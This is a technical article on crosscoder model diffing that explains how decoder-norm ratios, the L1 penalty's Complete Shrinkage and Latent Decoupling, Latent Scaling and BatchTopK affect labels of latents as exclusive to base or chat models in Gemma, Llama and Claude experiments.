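The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was not exclusive to either. The near-equal counts may be due more to Anthropic's models or training set-up than to crosscoders in general.

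Some of the base-only latents represented conversations unlike those that Anthropic trains Claude to have. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues stressed that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive latents, about 9,000 out of a million, made no immediate sense to them. They had more success when they picked a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it.

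The same note reports a second experiment that found three clusters, this time without fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues compared a single model's activations before and after an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The three clusters represented concepts present only before the MLP, both before and after it, and only after it. One latent in the last cluster fired on words indicating uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its main inputs were latents for the individual words. The exclusive label makes good sense here because the MLP apparently computed a general concept from specific ones.

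Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later reproduced the three clusters with artificial activations generated from a known set of shared and exclusive concepts. The experiment shows that a crosscoder can produce three clusters when exclusive concepts exist, but not that every latent in an outer cluster represents one. The L1 penalty can also put shared concepts in the outer clusters.

The three clusters don't always appear. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and saw no clear division into three groups. Their cut-offs gave 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared, but without separate clusters these counts depend heavily on the choice of cut-offs.

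Kissane and colleagues repeated the Claude experiment with their 16,384-latent crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found the same three clusters, with about 225 chat-specific latents and 60 base-specific ones. They did not know why the chat model had more, but suggested that the difference could be specific to Gemma 2 2B or to their training set-up.

When Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to this dictionary, they counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents, and left 1,369 without a label. Their cut-off of 0.9 on $\Delta$ equals 0.833 on $R$, so Kissane and colleagues probably used more extreme cut-offs. The choice of cut-offs also affects the ratio of chat-specific to base-specific latents, which fell from almost four to one in the original count to less than three to one in the new count.

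Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, picked out the interesting ones. They describe one from each cluster:

- Latent 12698, which is base-specific, seems to fire when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction.
- Latent 2325, which is chat-specific, seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts.
- Latent 15, which is shared, seems to fire at the end of an acronym in parentheses. In both models it makes a closing parenthesis more likely to come next.

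The two exclusive latents fire at nearly the same point in a conversation, so it is doubtful that either represents something the other model lacks. Both models may represent the start of a reply, but too differently for one latent to cover both.

Kissane and colleagues speculate that base-specific latents arise because fine-tuning has to delete and replace outdated representations of conversations between users and assistants. A commenter on their post offered a different explanation. If fine-tuning made a concept active on every token, the chat model's decoder bias could represent it, since the bias is added to every reconstruction and has no sparsity penalty. The latent would then need only a base decoder vector, so the chat model would appear to have lost the concept even though it was always active there. Nobody has shown that this happened in either experiment, but the decoder norms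 alone can't rule it out.

### Equal lengths, different directions

Both ratios use only the lengths of the decoder vectors, so a latent can count as shared even if its two vectors point in completely different directions. Such a latent would fire on the same tokens for both models but add a different vector to each reconstruction.

This can matter more than a difference in length. As Kassem and colleagues point out, a crosscoder also predicts the difference between the two models' activations. For each latent, this prediction includes its activation times the difference between its decoder vectors. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, the length of that difference is

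$$\left\|d^{\mathrm{ft}} - d^{\mathrm{base}}\right\|_2 = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta}$$

An exclusive latent with decoder norms of 1 and 0 has a difference of length 1. For a shared latent with two norms of 1, the result depends on the cosine similarity, $\cos\theta$:

| Cosine similarity | Length of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 2 |

If a perfectly "shared" latent's two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the latent contributes a larger difference between the models, per unit of activation, than an exclusive latent whose larger decoder norm is the same. A researcher who reads only the exclusive latents will miss this difference.

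Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared latents were highly aligned, which they took as a sign that the latents represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. But a few thousand, roughly as many as the latents exclusive to one model, had a very low or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further. Kissane and colleagues also found that the vast majority of shared latents were well aligned, with some very low and negative exceptions.

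Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with versions fine-tuned only to be helpful. The cosine similarities peaked near 1, with a broad tail that reached below zero. Shared latents with low similarity tended to fire on specific contexts, often on a single token. In their artificial data, rotating the shared concepts further between the two models produced more low similarities. This supports the idea that low similarity can reflect a concept that both models have but use differently, though in real models it may have other causes too.

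Another possible cause is how the decoder vectors are initialized. Minder and colleagues start each latent with identical decoder vectors for the two models, so their cosine similarity begins at 1. Kissane's published code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, instead draws separate random vectors of equal length. In 2,304 dimensions, such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 above or below zero. A latent that never fired would keep these vectors, so it would count as perfectly shared despite a similarity near zero. Some of the low values in that replication could therefore belong to latents that barely trained. The clearly negative values need a different explanation, because random vectors in so many dimensions almost never point in roughly opposite directions.

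The alignment of shared latents also seems to depend on the type of crosscoder. Minder and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.9 for 90% of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder, but for only 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. They describe the alignment as strong in both cases, but the remaining 39% in the BatchTopK crosscoder amount to about 24,000 latents, compared with 134 chat-only ones. A similarity just under 0.9 is not a large change, but these latents could well contain a large part of what fine-tuning did. Minder and colleagues list their limited study of shared latents as a weakness and expect shared latents to capture important differences.

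For exclusive latents, the cosine similarity is not very informative because one of the vectors has almost no length. It is also hard to interpret when two models were trained separately, because nothing aligns the directions they use for the same concept. We would therefore expect a similarity near zero even for a concept that both models have. Chaudhari and colleagues found many shared latents with a similarity near zero in a standard crosscoder and concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common, but this doesn't necessarily follow. A change of direction is more informative for a fine-tuned model, which starts from its base model's weights and inherits its directions.

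Chaudhari and colleagues used a modified crosscoder that forced some latents to have the same decoder vector for both models. Among the other shared latents, they found some whose two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity close to −1. These are harder to explain, since unrelated directions should be nearly perpendicular, not opposite.

### When one model has larger activations

A decoder vector has to be long enough to reproduce the activations it was trained on. If the fine-tuned model's activations are larger overall, its decoder vectors will be longer too, even for concepts that fine-tuning did not change. Minder and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's larger activations shifted the histogram to the right.

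Suppose that fine-tuning makes every activation 25% larger and changes nothing else. Every latent's fine-tuned decoder vector should then be 1.25 times as long as its base one, which gives a $\Delta$ of 0.6 and an $R$ of 0.556. All the latents would be at the edge of the shared range that Minder and colleagues use. If the activations grew slightly more, the latents would have no label, but they would not count as fine-tuned-only until the activations were five times as large as in the base model.

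A difference in scale can more easily move a latent across an outer cut-off if the latent is close to it. With the same 25% increase, a latent would count as fine-tuned-only if its base vector, corrected for scale, was less than 25% as long as its fine-tuned vector. It would count as base-only if its corrected fine-tuned vector was less than 16% as long as its base vector. The difference in scale alone would therefore tend to produce more fine-tuned-only latents than base-only ones. This may account for part of the gap between the 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues.

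The usual remedy for a difference in average activation size is to normalise the activations before training. Kissane's code estimates the average length of each model's activations and rescales them so that the average is $\sqrt{2304} = 48$ for both models. The replication still had more chat-specific than base-specific latents, so a difference in average activation size can't be the main reason for that imbalance.

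A crosscoder trained on normalised activations works only on activations normalised in the same way, so anyone who uses it later must either rescale the inputs or build the scaling factors into the crosscoder's weights. The second option is convenient, but it changes the decoder norms. If the fine-tuned model's activations were originally 25% larger than the base model's, building in the factors multiplies $a/b$ by 1.25 for every latent and shifts the histogram back to the right. The same crosscoder can therefore give two different sets of labels, so anyone who publishes counts should state which version of the weights they used.

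Whether normalised ratios are better depends on what made the activations larger. Gemma 2, like most current language models, rescales the residual stream vector before passing it to each layer. If fine-tuning enlarges the whole vector evenly, the next layer receives the same input as before, so it makes sense to remove the difference in size. Minder and colleagues, however, take the shift to show that the chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model.

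Normalisation can also mislead if the growth is uneven. Suppose fine-tuning adds one large component to every activation, which makes the vectors 25% longer on average, and leaves all other concepts unchanged. Normalising would shrink those unchanged concepts by a fifth in the fine-tuned model. Their $\Delta$ would fall to 0.4, the other edge of the shared range, and they would appear to have weakened, whereas the unnormalised ratios would correctly show no change.

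## How the L1 penalty labels shared concepts as exclusive

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has nothing to reconstruct in the base model, so the latent's base decoder vector should shrink towards zero. Taking a zero norm to mean that the base model lacks the concept reverses this inference. Minder and colleagues tested the reversed inference and found that it often fails in L1 crosscoders.

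Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) had a practical reason to check the norm comparison. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they report that it classified thousands of Gemma 2 2B latents as chat-only, but most of the ones they examined seemed like noise. That would be odd if these latents represented the new concepts that made the model an assistant.

A base activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. A latent with a base decoder norm of zero adds nothing to that reconstruction. If the latent's concept is still present in the base activation, it must be in the error, which Minder and colleagues call *Complete Shrinkage*, or in the part of the reconstruction that comes from other latents, which they call *Latent Decoupling*. The L1 penalty can cause both.

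### Complete Shrinkage

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the L1 penalty lowers activations by a fixed amount. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). It is a familiar side effect of the lasso, a form of linear regression with the same penalty. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* measured it in autoencoders for the six layers of Pythia 70M. In five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the real activations.

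Shrinkage distorts the comparison between two models, because subtracting the same amount from two unequal decoder norms changes their ratio. It also makes everything a bit too small, which is its main effect when there is only one model.

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model whenever it is present. Fix the latent's activation at 1, so that its contribution to each model is just its decoder norm, $a$ for the chat model and $b$ for the base model. The loss is then

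$$(1 - a)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + \lambda (a + b)$$

The two norms don't interact, so each one shrinks just as an activation does in a single autoencoder. For a true strength $s$, minimising $(s - b)^2 + \lambda b$ gives

$$b = \max\left(0,\ s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The same formula holds for $a$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat norm falls from 1 to 0.7 and the base norm from 0.3 to 0. The decoder-norm ratio $\Delta$ is therefore 1, its maximum, although the true strengths give 0.85. Minder and colleagues' cut-offs assign no label to a latent at 0.85, so this latent gets the chat-only label only because of the penalty.

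Fixing the activation at 1 is harmless here, since any other constant activation would give the same ratio.

The distortion also affects concepts that survive the penalty. The following values keep the chat strength at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.6:

| True base strength | Learned base norm | True $\Delta$ | Learned $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
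| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

A latent should count as chat-only if its concept is at most 20% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. In this example, the L1 penalty raises that limit to 44%.

The distortion depends on how strong the concept is relative to $\lambda$. If the strengths were 10 and 3 instead of 1 and 0.3, the learned norms would be 9.7 and 2.7, and $\Delta$ would be 0.86, close to the true value of 0.85. Complete Shrinkage is thus a problem for concepts with a weak trace in the base model, while a strong concept can be 70% weaker in the base model without triggering it. Lowering $\lambda$ would reduce the distortion, but more latents would then fire on each token, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

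The threshold is different in the L1 crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, because their loss uses unsquared errors. When a base decoder vector starts to grow from zero, each unit of length and activation lowers the loss by half the cosine similarity between the vector and the base error, while the penalty adds $\lambda$, which they set to about 0.04. The vector therefore stays at zero if the cosine similarity, averaged over the tokens where the latent fires, is below about 0.08. Random noise rarely exceeds this threshold, but a real trace of a concept also falls below it if it accounts for less than 8% of the length of the error.

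### Latent Decoupling

Here the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other latents. The simplest case is a pair of twins. Take a shared latent with activation $\alpha$ and replace it with two latents that fire on the same tokens with the same activation. One twin keeps the chat decoder vector and has a base vector of zero. The other keeps the base decoder vector and has a chat vector of zero. Each model still gets $\alpha$ times its old vector, so both reconstructions are unchanged. So is the penalty:

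$$\alpha \left(\|d^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + \|d^{\mathrm{chat}}\|_2\right) = \alpha \left(\|d^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + 0\right) + \alpha \left(0 + \|d^{\mathrm{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

The L1 loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared latent or with one chat-only and one base-only latent, so it does not push training toward the shared latent a researcher would want.

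Splitting such a latent still has a drawback, because the twins take up two places in the dictionary where one would do. But splitting can save a place when the models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that both models represent "dangerous request" when a user asks about explosives, only the chat model also represents it at the end of the user's turn, and only the base model represents it in crime novels. Because each latent has a single activation value for both models, a clear description needs three latents, one for each situation. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two, by having a chat-only latent fire wherever the chat model uses the concept and a base-only latent fire wherever the base model does.

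With all strengths and decoder norms equal to 1, the count on each kind of token is as follows, with the penalty in units of $\lambda$:

| Models using the concept | Active latents, three-latent version | Penalty | Active latents, two-latent version | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-latent version frees a place in the dictionary, which the crosscoder can use to reduce its error elsewhere. We therefore expect Latent Decoupling mostly where fine-tuning has changed when the model uses a concept. In the example, the chat-only label is partly right, because the latent fires at the end of the user's turn, where only the chat model represents the concept. But it also fires on the question about explosives, where both models represent it.

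The tie exists only because the L1 crosscoder adds the two decoder norms. With the stacked norm, the penalty on a token where both models use the concept would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the shared latent and still 2 for the twins, so training would favour the shared latent. The sum was supposed to make exclusive latents possible, and it does so partly by letting a shared latent split in two without increasing the penalty. Dumas and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a penalty on total activation strength, whereas true sparsity would limit the number of active latents. The shared latent counts as one active latent and the twins count as two, which is the main reason to expect fewer twins from a BatchTopK crosscoder.

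### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues check for these errors with *Latent Scaling*, which takes a latent's chat decoder vector and activation values and measures how much of the pattern they form is present in the base model's activations. The method doesn't use the latent's base decoder vector, because that vector may be wrong.

Let $f_t$ be the latent's activation on token $t$, $d$ its chat decoder vector and $y_t$ the base activation on that token. Multiply the latent's whole contribution by a single number $\beta$ and choose the $\beta$ that brings it closest to the base activations:

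$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta f_t\, d - y_t\right\|_2^2$$

This is least squares with one unknown. Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \|d\|_2^2 \sum_t f_t^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_t f_t\, (d \cdot y_t) \;+\; \sum_t \|y_t\|_2^2$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, (d \cdot y_t)}{\|d\|_2^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

The numerator adds up how far each base activation points along $d$, with more weight on tokens where the latent fires strongly. Tokens where it doesn't fire add nothing. The fit has no sparsity penalty to pull $\beta$ towards zero. Minder and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on single-model autoencoders. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* froze a trained autoencoder, gave each latent one adjustable scale and trained the scales without a penalty, which cut the reconstruction error by about 6%.

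The same calculation with the chat activations gives $\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}$, and the ratio of the two scales is the measure of specificity:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

A $\nu$ near 0 means the latent's pattern is specific to the chat model, and a $\nu$ near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Minder and colleagues explain $\beta$ with a simplified case in which the latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and an activation of either 0 or 1. Then $\beta$ is the strength of the concept multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. For example, if a latent fires on 100 tokens and the concept is present in the chat model on all 100 with strength 1, then $\beta^{\mathrm{chat}} = 1$.

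| The concept in the base model (invented) | $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 0.3 on all 100 tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strength 1 on 30 of the 100 tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strength 1 on all 100 tokens | 1 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same $\nu$, although in one the base model always represents the concept faintly, and in the other it represents the concept fully but less often. So $\nu$ can't distinguish between these two quite different effects of fine-tuning.

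The table also helps show why a ratio is better than $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ alone. If the latent also misfired on 25 tokens where neither model has the concept, both scales would fall by a fifth and $\nu$ would stay the same. Interference from superposition is harder to remove, because even a truly chat-specific direction overlaps a little with other directions in the base model, so $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ is rarely exactly zero.

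### Telling the two faults apart

A high $\nu$ is a reason to doubt a chat-only label, but it doesn't identify the cause of the error. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on each of the two parts of the activations.

For the *error ratio* $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, they replace $y_t$ with a model's activation minus the contributions of every latent except the one they are testing. In the chat model, this remainder still includes the latent's own contribution, so the latent's scale should be about 1. In the base model, the scale should be about 0 if the concept is absent. A higher value means that the base model's error contains something the latent could have explained, which points to Complete Shrinkage.

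The *reconstruction ratio* $\nu^r$ replaces $y_t$ with the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations. The latent adds nothing to the base reconstruction, so a high value means that other latents contribute the same pattern to it, which suggests Latent Decoupling.

If a latent's base decoder norm is exactly zero, the base error and the base reconstruction sum to the raw base activations. Because the formula for $\beta$ is linear in $y_t$, the scales for the error and the reconstruction also add up to the scale for the raw activations.

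The two faults give opposite results in simple cases:

| Case | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths of 1 and 0.3, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.3 | 0 |
| Twins that always fire together, negligible shrinkage | 0 | 1 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has a length of 0.7. The remaining strength is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the scales are $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ and $1/0.7 = 1.43$. Their ratio is 0.3, the true ratio of strengths, which the decoder norms did not preserve.

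A chat-only latent passes the check, and is called a *verified specific latent*, if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. An error ratio of 0.2 corresponds to the cut-off of 0.9 on $\Delta$, since both allow a base strength of up to 20% of the chat strength. The cut-off for the reconstruction ratio is looser because overlap with other latents usually raises this ratio somewhat, even for latents that are truly specific to the chat model.

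To test these ratios, Minder and colleagues also measured how much each scaled latent in the L1 crosscoder reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of the two reductions correlated strongly with both $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ and $\nu^r$.

However, Latent Scaling only measures a concept's strength along the chat decoder vector. If fine-tuning rotated the concept's direction without changing its strength, $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ would shrink in proportion to the cosine similarity between the old and new directions. A concept that is equally strong in both models but has perpendicular directions would have a $\nu$ of about 0 and be classified as chat-specific. A low $\nu$ therefore shows that the base model doesn't have this direction on these tokens, but not that it lacks the concept.

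The calculation doesn't require a crosscoder, because it uses only a direction, a set of activation values and the two models' activations. Dumas and colleagues applied it to an ordinary autoencoder trained on the chat model alone and found many more chat-specific latents than in the crosscoder. It worked less well with an autoencoder trained on the base model, because the latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable.

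### How many labels fail

Minder and colleagues computed the ratios for the 3,176 chat-only latents of their L1 crosscoder on 50 million tokens. They discarded latents with negative base scales, 46 for the reconstruction and one for the error. They also used a sample of shared latents to see what values are normal for a concept present in both models.

Of the 3,176 latents labeled chat-only, 2,132 (67.1%) had a $\nu$ above 0.6, so their labels were wrong by this standard. Only 13 had a $\nu$ below 0.2.

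They repeated the experiment on two pairs of Llama models and on two pairs in which both models had already been fine-tuned. One of these last two pairs is Gemma's chat model and Meditron3, a version of it trained further on medical text. The other is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and Nemotron, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

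| Models | Fine-tuned-only latents | $\nu$ above 0.6 | False-label rate | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 67.1% | 1,044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 49.5% | 1,232 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 58.1% | 773 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 | 95.5% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | 59 | 58 | 98.3% | 1 |

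The share of exclusive labels that are false is highest in the pairs with the fewest false labels. The L1 crosscoder produced far fewer false labels on Meditron3 than on Gemma's chat model, but Meditron3 had almost no truly exclusive latents, so nearly all the exclusive labels were false. An auditor studying the effects of a small amount of extra training faces the same problem. The rates for BatchTopK crosscoders on the same five pairs ranged from 0% to 13.4%.

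The percentages are less precise than they look. Minder and colleagues also list how many latents fall below various cut-offs, and the two sets of counts don't match. For Llama 3.1 8B, they give 1,210 latents above 0.6 and 1,594 below it, which add up to more than the total of 2,442. With the counts below 0.6, the false-label rate for that pair falls to 35%, and the other four range from 57% to 97%. The Llama 3.1 8B estimate also rests on less data, only 10 million tokens. Many of the L1 labels look false under either set of counts, but it is safer to say that between a third and nearly all of them are false, depending on the model pair, than to give figures with a decimal place.

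Some of the latents falsely labeled exclusive probably represent concepts that fine-tuning strengthened, and the mistake was to present them as new. A base strength of 60% of the chat strength corresponds to a $\Delta$ of 0.7, which is outside the shared range.

Both faults appear in the separate ratios for Gemma. On the reconstruction ratio, 18% of the chat-only latents fell within the central 95% of the distribution for shared latents, and 3.5% fell within the central 50%. These latents are the clearest candidates for Latent Decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, above the 0.2 cut-off for Complete Shrinkage.

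A stricter cut-off on $\Delta$ wouldn't fix this. The shrinkage example has a $\Delta$ of exactly 1, the maximum, so any cut-off that excluded it would exclude every other latent too. In the real crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, looked up their ranks by $\Delta$, and found little relation between the two rankings.

Firing frequency is more informative. Across the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, its rank correlation with the error ratio was 0.83, so the latents that fire most often are the most likely to be affected by Complete Shrinkage. The simple derivation doesn't predict this, because frequency cancels out of it. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports the same discrepancy in single-model autoencoders, where frequent latents needed the largest corrections, but does not fully explain it.

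An automated interpretability test is consistent with the suspicion that many chat-only latents were noise. Llama 3.3 70B described each latent using examples of text that activated it. The score measured how well the description distinguished new activating examples from similar text that did not activate the latent. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those with the highest error and reconstruction ratios scored much lower than those with low ratios.

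To check whether the problem was specific to this crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also ran Latent Scaling on the smaller, independently trained L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. That crosscoder was trained on conversations that marked the speakers with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels instead of Gemma's template tokens. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the shared range, almost the same share as before, and 1.1% were within the central half. The error ratios were even higher. Some of the chat-only latents were still clearly distinct from the shared ones, so the L1 crosscoder finds real differences as well as false ones.

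None of these experiments has a known right answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken created a test that does by generating artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. The false positives included shared concepts labeled as exclusive and latents that matched no concept. Their crosscoders used BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, so the penalty can't be the only source of false labels. They also tested a design that reserves some latents for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vector at zero. It found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives too. In that design, a zero norm is not evidence about the base model, because it was set before training.

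### Twins that fire in different places

If Latent Decoupling occurs, some chat-only latents should have nearly the same direction as base-only latents. Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent in their L1 crosscoder with the base decoder vector of every base-only latent. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Such matches can't arise by chance in 2,304 dimensions, even among the 4.5 million possible pairs.

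They then checked whether the two latents in each pair fire together. They counted a latent's activation as high if it was above 70% of the pair's maximum, and low if it was below 30%. The divergence score is the share of tokens with a high activation on which one latent is high and the other is low. It ranges from 0, if the two always fire strongly together, to 1, if they never do. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some had a score close to 1.

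The simplest explanation for the other 40%, about 44 pairs, is an error. The two latents in each pair overlap substantially, and a single shared latent could have replaced both, at least on the tokens where both fire.

The 60% are harder to call errors. If the base model uses a direction in one set of contexts and the chat model uses it in another, one latent can't represent both uses, so two exclusive latents are the correct solution. The chat-only label is accurate in that only the chat model uses the direction in the second set of contexts, but it doesn't mean that fine-tuning created the concept.

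Latent Scaling doesn't catch this misreading. It uses only tokens where the chat-only latent fires, and on those tokens the base model doesn't have the direction, so the latent can pass both cut-offs. Minder and colleagues count this among the main limitations of their work, since a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has moved to new contexts.

The 109 pairs are also probably not all the cases. The search would miss a concept that the base model reconstructs with several latents together, and it didn't compare chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of shared ones. When fine-tuning extends a concept to new contexts, a crosscoder should ideally learn a shared latent for the contexts where both models use the concept and a chat-only latent for the new ones. A researcher who wants to know whether a chat-only concept is new should therefore search the shared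 latents too.

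## BatchTopK: limiting the number of active latents instead of penalising decoder norms

The L1 penalty causes both faults because it penalises decoder norms. A BatchTopK crosscoder instead limits the number of active latents and otherwise trains only to reconstruct the two models' activations. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced the method for sparse autoencoders in 2024, and Minder and colleagues applied it to crosscoders to see whether the false labels would disappear.

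### The selection rule

The encoder and decoders work as before. For each latent $i$ on each token $t$ in a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder computes a score:

$$v_i(t) = f_i(t)\left(\|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|_2\right)$$

Apart from the factor $\lambda$, this score is what the latent would have added to the L1 penalty on that token. The crosscoder keeps the activations with the $n \cdot k$ highest scores in the batch at their full value and sets the rest to zero. Like the penalty, the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the decoder vectors.

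The number $k$ is an average, and some tokens get more latents than others. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k = 2$:

| Score | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Second token | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four highest scores are 9, 6, 5 and 4, so three latents stay active on the first token and one on the second. An ordinary TopK rule would keep two per token, so it would drop the 5 and keep the 2.

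A latent that BatchTopK never selects gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it would stay dead. To train dead latents, Minder and colleagues add an auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32. This loss uses up to 512 of them to reconstruct the part of each model's activations that the active latents missed, and penalises the remaining error.

During training, the latents active on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be awkward when analysing a single prompt. After training, the crosscoder instead uses a fixed threshold $\theta$, and a latent is active whenever its score is above $\theta$. The threshold is the lowest score kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. In the example batch, that lowest score is 4.

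### Why both faults should become rarer

In the earlier example, a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Without the penalty, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + (0.3-b)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$. This gives the correct decoder-norm ratio, $\Delta = 0.85$. The concept's strength in the base model no longer has to exceed a threshold before the base decoder vector can grow, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. However, chance patterns can also lengthen this vector. Even if a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent's base decoder vector will pick up whatever tends to accompany the concept in the base model's activations.

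Latent Decoupling should become rarer because a pair of twins uses two active slots, while a single shared latent uses one. Each twin also ranks lower than the shared latent would. If both decoder norms are 1 and the activation is $f$, the shared latent scores $2f$ and each twin scores $f$, so BatchTopK is more likely to drop a twin.

This argument is strongest for twins that always fire together, since merging them saves both an active slot and a place in the dictionary. If the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens, describing it clearly takes three latents, while representing it with twins takes only two. Minder and colleagues expect a BatchTopK crosscoder to tend to learn three, but they note that dictionary capacity will limit this.

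The benefit of the third latent depends on the overlap. Here are two invented concepts, each present on 1,000 tokens in at least one model:

| Tokens with the concept in both models | In the chat model only | In the base model only | Slots used by three latents | Slots used by two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 495 | 495 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

A third latent frees 900 slots for the first concept but only 10 for the second, so in the second case the crosscoder may do better by using that place in the dictionary for something else. The resulting error would be small, because the base model would have the concept on only 10 of the 505 tokens where the chat-only twin would fire.

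A rare concept with a large overlap is more of a problem. If it occurs on one token in a million, a third latent frees at most one of the 100 million slots available for those million tokens at $k = 100$. BatchTopK therefore puts little pressure on the crosscoder to use a shared latent for it. An auditor may well be looking for a concept that rare.

Minder and colleagues checked for remaining near-duplicates by comparing the directions of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents with those of all latents with a $\Delta$ below 0.6. They found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9, whereas the L1 crosscoder had 109 such pairs between chat-only and base-only latents alone. But the BatchTopK crosscoder has so many fewer chat-only latents that we would expect only about five pairs at the L1 crosscoder's rate, so finding none is fairly weak evidence.

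### Results on Gemma and Llama

Minder and colleagues trained their two Gemma crosscoders on the same layer and text, with the same dictionary size and a target L0 of about 100. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents (0.2% of its dictionary), while the L1 crosscoder has 3,176 (4.3%).

The drop in exclusive latents didn't come at the expense of reconstruction. On held-out text, BatchTopK explained more of the variance for Gemma and for both Llama pairs, with a similar or slightly lower L0:

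| Base and chat models | Variance explained, L1 | Variance explained, BatchTopK | Chat-only latents, BatchTopK | With $\nu$ above 0.6 | False-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84.6% | 87.6% | 134 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 81.5% | 97 | 13 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.5% | 81.5% | 17 | 2 | 11.8% |

$\nu$ is the Latent Scaling ratio. The L1 crosscoders had false-label rates of 49.5% to 67.1% by the same test. The Llama rates are less certain than they look, especially the 11.8%, which comes from two errors among 17 latents.

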